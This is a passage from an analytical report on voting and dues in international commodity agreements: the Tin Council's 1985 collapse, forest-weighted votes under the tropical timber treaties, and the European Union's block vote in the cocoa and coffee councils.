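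Without quotas, a vote is worth much less. The two recent coffee disputes are consistent with this, since the Vietnamese exporters wanted a smaller bill and Brazil feared a larger one. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and a government that benefited from a wrong figure would have no reason to complain.

Under the 2022 coffee agreement, dues will no longer follow votes, but both will still rise with reported trade, except that a member with less than 0.25 per cent of all members' trade will pay a flat minimum of 0.25 per cent of the budget. On recent volumes that threshold is at least 520,000 bags a year, enough for about four proportional votes. A small exporter below it could overstate its trade and gain a vote or two without paying more. Many of these exporters also have the weakest statistics.

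## Votes, the floor price and the collapse of the Tin Council, 1981 to 1990

In the tin agreements, as in coffee and cocoa, members with more votes had to pay more. Payments grew under the Sixth Tin Agreement, which governments concluded in June 1981, because consuming members now had to share the cost of the buffer stock. Their contributions had previously been voluntary. The treaty set what each member had to contribute to the stock but had no rule for dividing the stock's debts if they exceeded its assets. When the council stopped trading in October 1985, it had liabilities of about £900 million.

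### Votes and money under the Sixth Agreement

The *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)* kept the usual voting formula and the cap of 450 votes. The council allocated the consumers' proportional votes according to their average tin consumption over the previous three calendar years. Producers' votes depended on mine output under separate rules in annex F, which excluded any period of export controls. Once controls began, the council could not recalculate the producers' percentages until four consecutive quarters had passed without them. A country therefore lost no votes by obeying its quota, whereas under the later coffee agreements it could. Controls ran from April 1982 to March 1986, so the producers' votes should have stayed much the same from the first session until after the collapse.

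The same percentages determined what each member paid towards a "normal" buffer stock of 30,000 tonnes, with producers and consumers each paying half. The council was to finance another 20,000 tonnes by borrowing against the tin it held and, if necessary, against government guarantees. When the agreement ended, members would share any loss on the stock in proportion to their contributions. But this covered only the money they had put in, and the treaty had no rule for debts beyond that. According to Mallory, the 1965 agreement, which first allowed the council to borrow against its tin, had a clause under which no country would be responsible for such debts without its consent. The Sixth Agreement had no such clause.

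Several large traders stayed out of the Sixth Agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Bolivia left after the Fifth, and Brazil had never joined. The six remaining producers accounted for 82 per cent of the output of the producing countries listed in the treaty, but the consumers that joined accounted for only about 49 per cent of listed consumption. Even provisional entry into force required 65 per cent of each, so the governments that had accepted the treaty used a fallback clause to put it into force provisionally among themselves on 1 July 1982.

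The remaining members of each class still shared 1,000 votes, but their payments did not rise in proportion to their votes. While the treaty was provisional, no member had to pay more than 125 per cent of the contribution based on its listed share. Japan had 17.2 per cent of listed consumption and would have held about 327 of the consumers' 1,000 votes, but it could not owe more than 21.5 per cent of the consumers' half. Because the two classes had to pay equal amounts, a shortfall among consumers also reduced what producers paid. On the treaty's figures, these rules give a normal stock of about 18,500 tonnes, close to the 20,000 that Mallory says members financed.

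### Buying at the floor, 1982 to 1984

Malaysia had helped to raise the price the council was trying to defend. In July 1981 a buyer, then unknown, began purchasing tin, and within four months the London price had risen 22 per cent to about £9,000 a tonne. The British Department of Industry's *Briefing for the House of Commons Select Committee on Industry and Trade* (1982) concluded that one of the buyer's main aims was apparently to justify a higher price range. Producers asked the council for a 20 per cent increase and got 6.85 per cent. Consumers holding half of the consumer votes could have blocked even the smaller increase. In 1986 the Malaysian government admitted that it had been behind the purchases.

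The scheme failed early in 1982, and the council's buffer stock manager had to buy heavily to stop the price from falling below the floor. A severe recession had cut demand, and consumption in 1981 was 85 per cent of production. In *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, Rogers (1990) calculates that the world produced about 110,000 tonnes more tin than it used between 1978 and 1983.

| Year | Tin bought for the buffer stock (tonnes) | Average London cash price (£ per tonne) |
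|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 51,665 | 7,301 |
| 1983 | 2,415 | 8,601 |
| 1984 | 6,727 | 9,212 |

The 1982 purchases equalled more than a quarter of the world's tin consumption in 1979. Much of this buying probably came before July, when the Sixth Agreement replaced the Fifth, because the stock already held 49,385 tonnes by then. As Rogers points out, the new agreement began with a lot of tin and little cash.

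Producing members cut their exports by almost 40 per cent for three years, but other suppliers filled much of the gap. Brazil's exports rose by more than half in 1984 to 14,278 tonnes, over a tenth of the world total. Smugglers in Southeast Asia put a similar amount on the market. Together, Brazil and the smugglers supplied about four times as much tin as the buffer stock bought that year. Council members' share of world production fell from 74 per cent in 1980 to 52 per cent in 1984.

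Exchange rates made the floor increasingly expensive to defend. It stayed at 29.15 Malaysian ringgit a kilogram from 1982 until the collapse (McFadden, 1986, *The Collapse of Tin*). But the ringgit followed the US dollar, while the council bought much of its tin in London and borrowed mostly in sterling. As the dollar rose against the pound, the floor rose in sterling from £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985.

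### How the council bought tin without cash

Banks would lend the council 70 to 75 per cent of the value of its tin. The manager could use the loan to buy more tin, pledge that tin for another loan, and repeat the process. At 75 per cent, a manager who starts with 1,000 tonnes can buy 750 more, then about 562, then about 422. If the price holds, the total approaches 4,000 tonnes, three-quarters of it bought with borrowed money.

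Borrowing against tin works badly when prices fall. At £10,000 a tonne, 4,000 tonnes are worth £40 million and can secure a debt of £30 million. If the price drops by a tenth, the tin is worth £36 million and the banks will lend only £27 million, so the council has to find £3 million in cash or pledge more tin. The rising dollar had the opposite effect until early 1985. It made new purchases more expensive in sterling but raised the value of the tin the banks already held as security.

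The manager also bought tin forward, agreeing a price in advance for later delivery. This required a deposit of only about 10 per cent, according to *UNCTAD-VII* (Raghavan, 1987). He matched most of these purchases with forward sales at whatever the market price would be around the time of delivery. If the price fell in the meantime, the council would still have to pay the agreed price for its purchases but would receive the lower market price for its sales.

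In other deals, known as "special borrows", a dealer bought tin and held it off the market while the council paid interest and commission. Because the dealer still owned the tin, it did not appear in the official stock. According to Rogers, the agreement let the manager control at most 62,823 tonnes. When auditors examined the position on 24 October 1985, they found 52,540 tonnes in the council's own name and 26,845 in the names of banks and brokers. Together, these holdings exceeded the limit by about 16,600 tonnes.

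The auditors put the council's gross liabilities at £897 million. Most of this was the price of tin the council had agreed to buy, although McFadden describes it as having borrowed over £900 million. Raghavan gives a bank debt of £340 million and forward purchases of 63,504 tonnes at an average of £8,900 a tonne, about £905 million in total. The eventual loss depended on what the tin sold for. The council had lost about £168 million on the forward purchases alone if the tin is valued at £6,250 a tonne, the price at which the London Metal Exchange settled its members' contracts in March 1986.

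### Warnings and suspension

Officials saw the danger well before the collapse. In February 1984 the Bank of England told representatives of the London Metal Exchange not to assume that any government would step in if the manager ran out of money. It also informed the British trade department. A few brokers stopped taking the council's business, but others continued. The Bank did not warn commercial banks because it considered lending risks their own responsibility.

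In March 1985 the council authorised the manager to trade below the floor price but left the floor unchanged. The pound then recovered against the dollar, and the sterling value of the council's tin fell. Banks asked for more security and brokers for larger deposits. In May the executive chairman, who headed the council's staff, warned members that if the market collapsed, the tin would probably not cover the debts, and that members would ultimately have to pay the difference.

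In June, British officials told the exchange that there was little hope of a government guarantee. The manager could still squeeze traders who had promised to deliver tin they did not own. According to McFadden, the extra charge for getting tin one day sooner reached £800 a tonne before the exchange capped it at £90. On 20 September the manager urged governments to put up more money. The producers' association, formed in 1983, planned to contribute £60 million, and one producing country offered an early payment but never made it. The banks froze the council's credit, and on 24 October the manager suspended operations.

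Tin had sold for £8,330 a tonne the day before. Within weeks it was trading at about £6,000 on the smaller markets, and it later fell below £4,000.

### Could Malaysia block a lower floor?

In 1985, some consuming members, including Canada, wanted to lower the floor price, but Malaysia strongly opposed this. Mallory writes that Malaysia could block any change alone, because of how votes were allocated and because significant changes required two-thirds of the votes in each class. If so, Malaysia's vote share would have been an important cause of the collapse.

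The treaty does not support this. Article 15 made a simple distributed majority the rule for every decision unless the treaty specified another rule. Neither article 27, on floor and ceiling prices, nor article 31, on reviewing prices when exchange rates changed, specified one. Article 8 listed price-setting among the simple-majority powers that the council could not delegate, as the Fifth Agreement had.

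The producers' votes in the next table are estimates based on the shares listed in the treaty, which mostly reflect mine output in 1980. The actual votes will have differed somewhat because the council recalculated the shares at its first session.

| Producing member | Listed share of output | Calculated votes |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 35.15% | 420 |
| Thailand | 19.28% | 232 |
| Indonesia | 18.62% | 225 |
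| Australia | 5.95% | 75 |
| Zaire | 1.81% | 26 |
| Nigeria | 1.43% | 22 |

Malaysia had more than the 334 votes needed to block a two-thirds decision, but fewer than the 500 needed to block a simple majority. Whatever its exact number of votes, it could not have reached 500, because no member could hold more than 450. If all the producers voted, the other five could have outvoted Malaysia by 580 to 420 and lowered the floor price, provided that consumers agreed.

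| Decision | Majority needed in each class | Could Malaysia block it alone if all producers voted? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the floor or ceiling price | Simple | No |
| Stop or limit buying at the floor | Simple | No |
| Borrow against the council's tin | Simple | No |
| Raise extra funds by other arrangements | Two-thirds | Yes |
| Restrict exports when the stock is 70 to 80 per cent full | Two-thirds | Yes |
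| Restrict exports when it is at least 80 per cent full | Simple | No |

However, Malaysia needed only Thailand or Indonesia to vote against the change to keep the floor where it was. An abstention by either would also have been enough, because the treaty counted only votes cast. If Indonesia had abstained, for example, the four remaining producers would have had 355 votes against Malaysia's 420. With only Australia's support, Malaysia would have fallen short by 495 votes to 505, but the votes are estimates and the margin is too small to rely on.

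According to Mallory, Malaysia was the most prominent of several producers that opposed a cut in the floor price. Mallory may therefore be right that a lower floor could not have passed, but for a different reason. Producers as a class had a veto, and Malaysia could use it if one other large producer abstained or also opposed the cut.

The March 1985 decision is further evidence against a Malaysian veto. It allowed the manager to trade below the floor, which needed the same majority as lowering the floor. Either Malaysia accepted this partial retreat or the other producers outvoted it.

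They also had reasons to avoid outvoting Malaysia on the floor price itself. Malaysia had considered leaving for a producers' cartel before the Sixth Agreement began. From July 1983 any member could give a year's notice of withdrawal without losing its share of the buffer stock, and the council could hardly have managed the market without its largest producer.

### Buying continued when the council could not decide

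The buffer stock manager had to buy tin at the floor price unless the council ordered otherwise, so the buying continued when the council was deadlocked. Article 29 set out how the buying could be stopped and, more importantly, how it would start again.

When the council was in session, it could suspend purchases by a simple majority in each class. Between sessions the executive chairman could suspend them, but had to call a meeting within 14 days. If that meeting confirmed the suspension, the council had to review it at least every six weeks. Buying resumed if any of these meetings failed to reach a decision. A suspension therefore needed repeated support from both classes, and producers with 500 votes could end it at the next review by withholding theirs.

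Article 31 had a similar rule for exchange rates. The chairman could suspend operations while the council considered new prices, but if the council could not agree on whether to continue the suspension, operations resumed. If it could not agree on new prices, the old ones stayed in force. So a rise in the dollar could raise the floor in sterling without a vote, and reversing that rise took a majority in both classes.

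The rule made sense because producers would have had little reason to trust the floor if consumers could have stopped purchases simply by refusing to agree. Consumers had the same protection at the ceiling, where selling continued unless the council decided to stop it.

But buying for too long was riskier than selling for too long, because a manager who runs out of tin still has the cash from selling it, while one who buys on credit can end up owing more than the tin is worth. The treaty required the manager to stop buying when the money ran out, but this limited him only if he could not borrow more. Export restrictions lapsed unless the council renewed them, and raising money in new ways needed a two-thirds majority in each class. A divided council could therefore keep buying tin much more easily than it could reduce supply or approve new ways to raise money.

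### Votes and the other causes

Mallory considers the members' conflicting aims the most important cause of the collapse. Consumers wanted a steadier price, while many producers wanted a higher one. Mallory ranks the failure to control outside producers and smugglers second, and the decision rules third. Prest (1986), in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, emphasizes the market, arguing that an agreement must set realistic prices and control a large share of production to survive.

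Strong evidence supports Prest's view. Export cuts kept tin prices high, and high prices encouraged Brazil to expand and made smuggling more profitable. The more producing members cut their exports, the more market share they lost. Voting rules could not have solved this, because the council had no power over Brazil. A lower floor price would have helped by making new production less attractive and reducing how much tin the manager had to buy, but it needed the agreement of the producers it would have hurt.

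Exchange rates explain the timing of the collapse better than its underlying cause. Rogers cites the economists Anderson and Gilbert, who suggest that the floor might have held if the dollar had kept rising. Perhaps it would have held for longer, but the manager would also have been buying at ever higher sterling prices, with loans that depended on those prices. Sales from the US strategic stockpile mattered less by then. They totalled about 13,000 tonnes between 1981 and 1983, which made the surplus worse, but were less than 400 tonnes in each of the next two years.

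Secrecy delayed a response. The council published its holdings every quarter, at least three months late, and left out the special borrows. Britain and the European Community tried to get fuller information in 1983, but members could not agree on a change. Rogers doubts whether the national delegates understood how much tin the manager really controlled. But the chairman's warning in May 1985 gave members five months to act, and some brokers kept dealing with the council even after learning of the risk. Better information would probably have reduced the losses, but there is less reason to think it would have led members to agree on prices.

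Borrowing was the main reason the collapse was so large. In 1958 the council had also spent all the buffer stock's money defending a floor price, but it survived because it had no bank debt and still owned a large amount of tin. The First Agreement, then in force, also required a simple distributed majority to change prices, so a similar voting rule preceded both that temporary setback and the later insolvency. Rogers suggests that a less resourceful manager would have failed earlier and left far smaller debts.

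Consumers also share responsibility for the borrowing. The council had to approve the terms of loans against its tin, and consumers holding 500 votes between them could have refused. On the treaty's figures, the European Community's members had about 554 votes, so they could have refused without Japan or Canada. Consumers could therefore have limited the debt without persuading Malaysia, but they could not fully control it, because the manager could also use forward deals, and restricting those needed the producers' agreement too.

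The voting rules therefore contributed to the collapse mainly by making it hard to lower the floor price. Producers could keep a price that the market no longer supported, and article 29 kept the manager buying at that price. Malaysia's share of the votes mattered less than the requirement for a majority in each class. Counting all 2,000 votes together would have let the consumers lower the floor with the support of a single producer, but it is hard to see why producers would have joined such a council.

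### The rescue and the lawsuits

After the suspension, the council had no power to make its members cover the debts. It could call for contributions to the normal buffer stock, but any further payment was voluntary. Britain was willing to pay its share, West Germany preferred to let the price fall, and Malaysia was reluctant to contribute.

Creditors then proposed a new company that would take over the council's tin and debts and sell the tin over three years. Governments would put in £200 million, brokers £50 million and banks £20 million. After months of bargaining, most members gave conditional support, but Indonesia and Thailand rejected the plan in March 1986. McFadden reports that they saw little point in spending foreign exchange on a scheme intended mainly to compensate banks and brokers.

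Neither country alone had enough votes to block a two-thirds decision, and together they had too few to block a simple majority. Their lack of votes made little difference, because a vote could not compel them to pay. Refusing to contribute gave a government more influence over the rescue than its votes did.

The fall in prices caused heavy job losses. In 1986 Malaysia closed 30 per cent of its mines and lost 5,000 jobs, and Thailand closed 40 per cent and lost 8,500. Bolivia, which had no vote in the council, lost more than 20,000 mining jobs, though high costs had been weakening its industry for years.

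Creditors first tried to recover their money from the council's own assets. The council had immunity from most lawsuits in Britain, but not where it had waived that immunity or where a creditor was enforcing an arbitration award. Standard Chartered Bank and two brokers used these exceptions, or tin they had not yet paid for, to secure early settlements, and little was left for the other creditors. English judges refused to wind the council up like a company or to appoint a receiver who could demand money from its members.

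The main question was whether the member states themselves were liable. In *Maclaine Watson & Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), creditors argued before the Court of Appeal that the council had no legal existence separate from its members; that, even if it did, the members shared responsibility for its debts, as partners in a firm might; and that the council had traded as the members' agent. The court rejected all three arguments, although one of the three judges would have held the states liable. The judges nevertheless called the members "at least morally obliged" to make sure the creditors received full payment.

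On 26 October 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed the creditors' appeal in *J H Rayner (Mincing Lane) Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry*. The treaty had given the council its own legal personality, which protected its members from the creditors' claims. The executive chairman had told the members in 1985 that they would ultimately have to cover the shortfall, but the courts found no legal duty to do so. In another case, *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Council and Commission*, the issues included the distribution of votes in the Tin Council and whether the European Community's institutions were liable for failing to control the council.

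The agreement expired in June 1989. In December, creditors who had sued the governments settled for £182.5 million, about 36 per cent of the £513 million they were claiming, and the governments admitted no liability. Britain and Japan made the settlement possible by paying more than their proportionate shares. Britain had offered £30 million and Japan £40 million. If members had divided the settlement as they divided contributions to the normal buffer stock, with half assigned to each class and then split by percentage, Britain would have owed about £11 million and Japan about £32 million.

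### Limits on liability and borrowing

Mallory reports that governments responded to the collapse by adding a clause to the natural rubber agreement that capped what a member could owe the organisation or its creditors at the amount of its contributions. The clause protected governments, but it did not stop a buffer stock from taking on debts it could not repay.

The cocoa agreement now in force goes further and bars its council from borrowing money. The tin collapse may be the reason, since the Tin Council had lost borrowed money and left its creditors unpaid, but this is an inference from the order of events. Mallory notes that the cocoa organisation had itself had trouble getting commercial credit, which could also explain the ban.

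Governments had also discussed restrictions on borrowing before the tin collapse. The Common Fund for Commodities, negotiated through the United Nations, was meant to finance buffer stocks, and the Sixth Tin Agreement of 1981 told the council to seek an association with it once it was operating. Raghavan explains that an organisation using the fund would have had to promise not to borrow elsewhere for its stock and to deposit a third of its maximum financing needs in cash. Governments would have guaranteed the other two-thirds. Under those terms, the tin council's forward purchases of about £565 million would have required about £188 million in cash and £377 million in guarantees, instead of deposits of about £57 million.

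Supporters of the fund therefore argued that it would have prevented the collapse. The fund would at least have forced governments to decide how much they were willing to risk before the manager bought the tin. The cocoa organisation no longer has a buffer stock to finance, so its borrowing ban restricts it much less than a similar ban would have restricted the Tin Council.

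## Tropical timber: votes for forests as well as exports, 1983 to 2006

The first tropical timber agreement, adopted in November 1983, had no buffer stock or export quotas, so its council never ran the risks that ruined the Tin Council. It also broke with the usual voting formula by giving producing members votes for the forest they held as well as the timber they exported. Forest is a stock, the amount a country has at a given time, whereas the other agreements based votes on flows, which are amounts measured over a period, such as exports, imports, mine output and consumption.

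The change fits the treaty's purpose. The International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), which administers the agreement, says conservation became at least as important as trade in the negotiations.

### The formula

The *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1983* (1983) gives producing and consuming members 1,000 votes each. It divides the producers' votes in three parts:

- 400 votes go in equal parts to Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, and each region's members share its part equally.
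- 300 votes follow each member's share of all producing members' tropical forest resources.
- 300 votes follow the average value of each member's net exports of tropical timber over the latest three years with final figures.

Outside Africa, a member of a region with *m* producers, a share *f* of the forest and a share *x* of the exports therefore holds

400/(3*m*) + 300*f* + 300*x*

votes, before rounding. The same split appears in Tractatenblad's *Internationale Overeenkomst inzake tropisch hout, 1994* (1995), which prints the second treaty, and in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (2008), which prints the third.

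African producers pool the votes the formula gives them and share them equally. Any votes left over go one at a time to the members with the highest individual results under the formula. In the annex to the 1983 treaty, twelve African countries had 243 votes, so each got 20, and the remaining three went to Gabon, Ivory Coast and Zaire. Zaire, which had the largest forest in Africa, therefore had 21 votes, and Sudan had 20.

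Consuming members each receive 10 basic votes, and the rest are distributed in proportion to the average volume of their net imports. Consumers receive no votes for their forests. The first two treaties averaged imports over three years. The 2006 treaty averages them over five and also stops a consumer's votes from rising by more than 5 per cent from one two-year budget period to the next.

Ordinary decisions need a simple distributed majority. A "special vote", which the council needs to appoint its executive director or adopt its rules, takes two-thirds of the producers' votes but only 60 per cent of the consumers', along with at least half of the members voting in each class. The lower threshold for consumers may have been meant to keep Japan from gaining a veto, since its 330 consumer votes in the 1983 annex were four short of a blocking share under a two-thirds rule. China now has 336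 votes, enough to block a decision under a two-thirds rule but 65 too few at 60 per cent.

### Peru and Vietnam

The International Tropical Timber Council (2026) approved members' votes for 2026–27 in Panama City in October 2025. Peru has a very large forest but small timber exports, and it received 27 votes. Vietnam received 37, with much less forest and much larger exports.

The table gives only totals, so the votes for exports have to be inferred. Thirteen Latin American members share a third of the 400 regional votes, about 10.3 each, which leaves 16.7 of Peru's votes for forest and exports together. Comparing Peru with India helps separate the two. India has 14.7 votes beyond its regional share of 13.3, and all of them should be for forest, because it imports a great deal of tropical timber and so probably has no net exports. Peru's ambassador told the council that his country has the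 fourth-largest tropical forest in the world. If Peru also has more forest than India under the treaty's definition, it gets at least 14.7 votes for forest and at most about two for exports.

Vietnam had 16 votes in 2023, according to the International Tropical Timber Council's report on its previous session (2025). Of these, 13.3 were regional, so its forest accounted for no more than 2.7. Its forest area cannot have changed much since then, so at least 21 of its present 37 votes come from exports.

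| Rule for dividing producers' votes | Peru | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Actual votes, 2026–27 | 27 | 37 |
| 400 by region and 600 by exports | 10–14 | 55–61 |
| Five basic votes each, the rest by exports | 5–11 | 62–69 |

Rounding in the published totals could move these limits by a few votes. The last row applies the coffee and tin formula to export value. The middle row keeps the regional votes and removes only the forest weight, which accounts for most of the difference. Vietnam now has about 1.4 times as many votes as Peru, but without the forest weight it would have roughly four times as many, or more.

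The same comparison would fail for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, formerly Zaire. It has 21 votes, the same as Mali, much of which is desert. Under the African rule, any votes a Congolese government gained by keeping its forest would go into a pool shared with 13 other states.

### Stock compared with flow

The argument for basing votes on forest stock is that a producer keeps votes by keeping its forest, whether or not it sells timber. Coffee exporters under the 1962 agreement also kept their votes when they sold less, but only because the treaty had fixed their quotas. The tin negotiators needed a special rule to leave periods of export control out of the calculation. Counting forest protects the votes of a state that restrains its trade, so no such rule is needed.

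Suppose a producer outside Africa has 10 per cent of the members' forest and 10 per cent of their exports, and each share gives it 30 votes. If its exports halve while the others' stay the same, its export votes fall to 16 and its total falls from 60 to 46. If all votes were allocated in proportion to exports, it would fall from 100 votes to 53.

The protection is only partial, because the other 300 votes still reward logging. If the same producer fells a tenth of its forest and doubles its exports for three years, its forest votes fall from 30 to 27 but its export votes rise from 30 to 55. It comes out 22 votes ahead for as long as the extra exports count. Once they stop, it is left about three votes worse off than it began. A government that cared about votes and had a short horizon would log. (For a stock that an agency wanted to limit, as it might installed AI chips, even the long-run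 incentive would point the wrong way.)

Stock votes do change slowly, as the council's last three distributions show.

| Producing member | 2023 | 2024–25 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| India | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Malaysia | 72 | 61 | 45 |
| Vietnam | 16 | 24 | 37 |

Malaysia must have lost its 27 votes mostly because its share of exports fell. Under the coffee formula, it would have lost about 73 for the same fall. This doesn't show whether Malaysia chose to sell less. A minister from Sarawak, one of its main timber states, told the council in 2024 about a shift from natural forest to plantations, but exports can fall for many reasons. The formula treats a country that chooses to sell less the same as one that has lost its customers.

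Votes that rest on a flow rather than a stock can also be made to change slowly. The negotiators of the 2006 treaty did this for the consumers' votes with a longer average and the 5 per cent limit. China's votes rose from 305 to 320 and then to 336, as fast as the limit allows. The limit applies only to increases, so Japan's votes could fall from 130 to 102 over the same period.

A country's share of the total forest can change even when its own forest does not. In *Entry into Force of the International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (2012), the secretariat proposed 52 votes for Peru, nearly twice what it has now. Only 25 producers had completed the formalities then, and Brazil was not among them, so a forest of the same size was a much larger part of the total.

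### What counts as forest

The first two treaties counted "productive closed broadleaved forests" as defined by the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency. This left out open woodland and conifers. The word "productive" presumably also left out forest where logging was banned. If so, a government that turned a timber forest into a national park could have lost votes, even though the treaties were meant partly for conservation.

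The 2006 treaty counts "natural closed forests and forest plantations" between the Tropics of Cancer and Capricorn. This removes the problem with parks but creates another, because a country keeps its votes if it replaces natural forest with a plantation of the same area, or logs selectively and leaves the canopy closed. The boundary is also arbitrary for Brazil, India and Mexico, since one of the tropics crosses each country.

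Alvarenga de Oliveira, Davenport and colleagues report in *3rd part of the United Nations Conference* (2005) that Colombia wanted votes to follow "tropical forest resources" rather than "tropical forests". India asked for more time for the producers to discuss the votes among themselves, and Côte d'Ivoire said that African members needed to consult further on theirs. The treaty adopted Colombia's phrase, with the new definition. The definition no longer mentions the FAO, so the treaty does not specify whose figures to use in a disagreement over how much forest a country has.

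Forest area is in some ways easier to check than trade, because outsiders can see it by satellite and smuggling doesn't distort the figures. But they first have to agree on how dense the trees must be for a forest to count as closed, and changing that threshold could shift more votes than years of felling.

### Votes for states that trade little

An exporter might fairly object that the formula gives a say over the timber trade to states with almost no stake in it. In 2026–27, the 14 African members have 291 votes between them and could block a special vote with the support of any one of Brazil, Indonesia, Thailand or Malaysia. Those four together have 326 votes, eight too few to block one. The objection applies more strongly to the regional votes than to the forest votes. Trinidad and Tobago, for example, has 10 votes, about as many as it would have with no forest and no exports.

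The strength of the objection depends on what the council decides. It mostly adopts guidelines on forest management and approves projects, and these concern a country with a large forest whether or not it exports. The objection would be strong if the council set export quotas. The cocoa negotiators reasoned similarly when they kept fine-cocoa producers from voting on quotas that did not apply to them.

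Forest votes also cost money, because members pay dues in proportion to their votes. Judging by the percentages in the secretariat's 2012 paper, that year's administrative budget was about $7.3 million, or roughly $3,700 a vote. A state that leaves its forest standing therefore pays more in dues while earning less from timber. The 2006 treaty eased this slightly by charging consuming countries 80 per cent of some operating costs, such as studies and expert meetings.

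Many of the states that gain from the formula make little use of it. At the Panama session the executive director said that only one of the 14 African members was up to date with its dues, and suggested falling project funding as a possible reason. Members in arrears cannot vote, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–31 October 2025* (2025). The session opened without a quorum because too few producers had come. It reached one on the third day, when the treaty's requirement drops, and only by counting proxies. Panama, which had 13 votes of its own, held proxies for another 192 votes from ten other producers, eight of them African.

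### Did the forest votes make a difference?

The forest votes may have affected when the 2006 treaty took effect. It needed at least 12 producers with 600 of the 1,000 producer votes in its annex, which were based partly on forests. Brazil, with 157 votes, had signed but not ratified. Adding up the annex votes of the producers that had completed the formalities gives 588 without Benin and 605 with it. Benin ratified on 7 December 2011, and the treaty entered into force that day, almost six years after its adoption. It would probably have done so sooner if votes had been based on exports alone, because the major exporters Malaysia and Indonesia had both ratified by early 2009, and the missing country, Brazil, had the largest forest.

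It is hard to find any effect inside the council. Under all three treaties, members are to seek consensus before voting, which Brazil's delegate called the "golden rule" in 2005. Members have kept to it even when it was inconvenient. In November 2014 they could not agree on a new executive director and put the decision off to the next session, although a special vote could have settled it (IISD 2014). According to ITTO's record of that next session, the chair was still appealing for consensus with four candidates left. Members may have counted votes in private before deciding what to accept, but such bargaining leaves no record.

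Nobody appears to have tested whether the forest votes led any government to keep more forest. It would be surprising if they did, because a producer outside Africa needs a third of one per cent of all members' forest to gain a single vote, and it then pays dues on that vote. The votes also control little money, since projects depend on voluntary contributions and donors can choose which ones to fund. Peru's ambassador credited the organisation with 62 projects worth $22 million, which are a much better reason for Peru to belong than its 27 votes.

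Members will have a chance to change the formula before the present agreement expires in December 2029. The council's working group has listed votes and contributions among the topics for a successor agreement, and formal negotiations are due to begin in 2027, according to ITTO's *ITTC-61 concludes in Panama with $3.4 million in new funding*.

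## The European Community and Union as one voting member, 1970 to 2026

Some timber producers lend one another their votes for a session, but European states have gone much further in combining theirs. Each state had its own votes in the tin council, whereas in the coffee and cocoa councils of 2026 the European Union is a single member and casts one block of votes for its 27 states. The change began with a dispute over who had the power to join commodity agreements.

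### Who had the power to join

The European Economic Community took over its members' trade policy in 1970, at the end of a transitional period. After that, a member state could not make an ordinary tariff agreement on its own. Commodity agreements were harder to classify because they regulated trade but could also set up buffer stocks that needed funding. The Commission, the Community's executive, argued that these were trade agreements and that only the Community should join. The Council, made up of the member governments, argued that they went beyond trade and that the states should join too.

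Both joined while the argument continued. By July 1981 the Community belonged to the wheat, cocoa, tin, coffee and olive oil agreements, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (*HC Deb 22 July 1981 vol 9 c159W*, 1981). But membership gave the Community no extra votes. In the tin council, European states were separate consuming members, and their combined votes mattered only if they voted the same way. Under the Sixth Tin Agreement they had about 554 of the consumers' votes, enough to block a price change together, but no single state could block one alone.

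The Commission took the dispute to court over a planned agreement on natural rubber, which was to have a large buffer stock. The European Court of Justice's *Draft International Agreement on Natural Rubber Case (Opinion 1/78)* (1979) gave each side part of what it wanted. It held that trade policy covered more than traditional trade and tariff agreements, so the rubber agreement fell within the Community's powers. The Community could join alone if its own budget financed the buffer stock. If the states paid directly, they had to join too, because they needed a say over how their money was used.

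By this test the states belonged in the tin council too, since each paid its own contribution to the stock. A common vote could not have settled the disagreement between Britain and West Germany over rescuing the stock, because neither government could commit the other's money.

After the ruling, the same argument could still arise over every new agreement. In March 1981 the Council and the Commission therefore set the legal question aside in a working arrangement known by its document number, PROBA 20. The Community and its member states would both take part in commodity agreements, with a joint delegation, a common position and a single spokesman.

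The dispute became easier to settle once the agreements had no stocks to finance. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2008)157* (2008) records that in September 2007 the Council accepted that the new coffee agreement was mainly about cooperation on trade, which was a matter for the Community alone. The Community would also pay the dues from its own budget, so the court's test led to the same conclusion. The Commission proposed that the Community join without its member states.

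### Cocoa: two rules for one block of votes

Two of the cocoa treaty's rules on the Union's votes seem at first to conflict. Under article 4, the Union casts the total of its member states' votes on matters within its competence, and the states cannot then vote individually. This rule goes back at least to the 2001 agreement, printed with the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 18 November 2002* (2002). Article 10, however, gives the Union votes "as a single Member", calculated with the ordinary import formula.

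The two methods can give different totals because every importing country gets at least five votes. Counting the states separately gives each small importer this minimum, while a single large member gains nothing from it. The International Cocoa Organization listed 929 votes for the Union in October 2021, the sum of the votes listed for its 27 states, 17 of which had the minimum.

So the organisation evidently added up the states' votes. Treating the Union as one importer with the same total imports would have given it between about 922 and 929 votes, depending on how much those 17 states imported. Article 4 is probably best read as determining the number of votes and article 10 as determining who holds them, although the drafting is untidy because article 10 refers to its own formula.

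The choice between the two methods could matter more for the import figures. The treaty counts net imports of beans but gross imports of cocoa products. Suppose a Dutch factory imports 1,000 tonnes of beans, makes 800 tonnes of paste and sells it all to Germany. The Netherlands then has net imports of 1,000 tonnes of beans, and Germany has imports of 800 tonnes of paste, equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of beans under the conversion factor. Adding the two states' figures gives 2,000 tonnes, although only 1,000 entered the Union. Even if all the Union's imports were double counted in this way, correcting the error would leave the Union with roughly 900 of the importers' 1,000 votes.

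The Union is also exempt from the cap of 400 votes. With the cap, on the 2021 figures, the Union would have kept 400 votes, and Russia and Switzerland, the only other importing members, would have divided the remaining 600 in proportion to their imports. Russia's votes would have risen from 47 to about 397, enough for a veto. But the exemption lets the Union outvote the other two on anything.

Where the treaty counts members as well as votes, it does matter that the Union is one member. An amendment needs the acceptance of 75 per cent of importing members and 85 per cent of their votes. With only three importing members, all three must accept, so Switzerland, with 24 votes, could have blocked an amendment in 2021. If the Union had counted as 27 members, it could have met both requirements by itself.

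A special vote also requires a majority of importing members to be present. Russia and Switzerland could therefore prevent one by both staying away, but they could not defeat it by voting against it. The rules that count members protect these two importers much more than their votes do.

### The coffee importers' table for 2025/26

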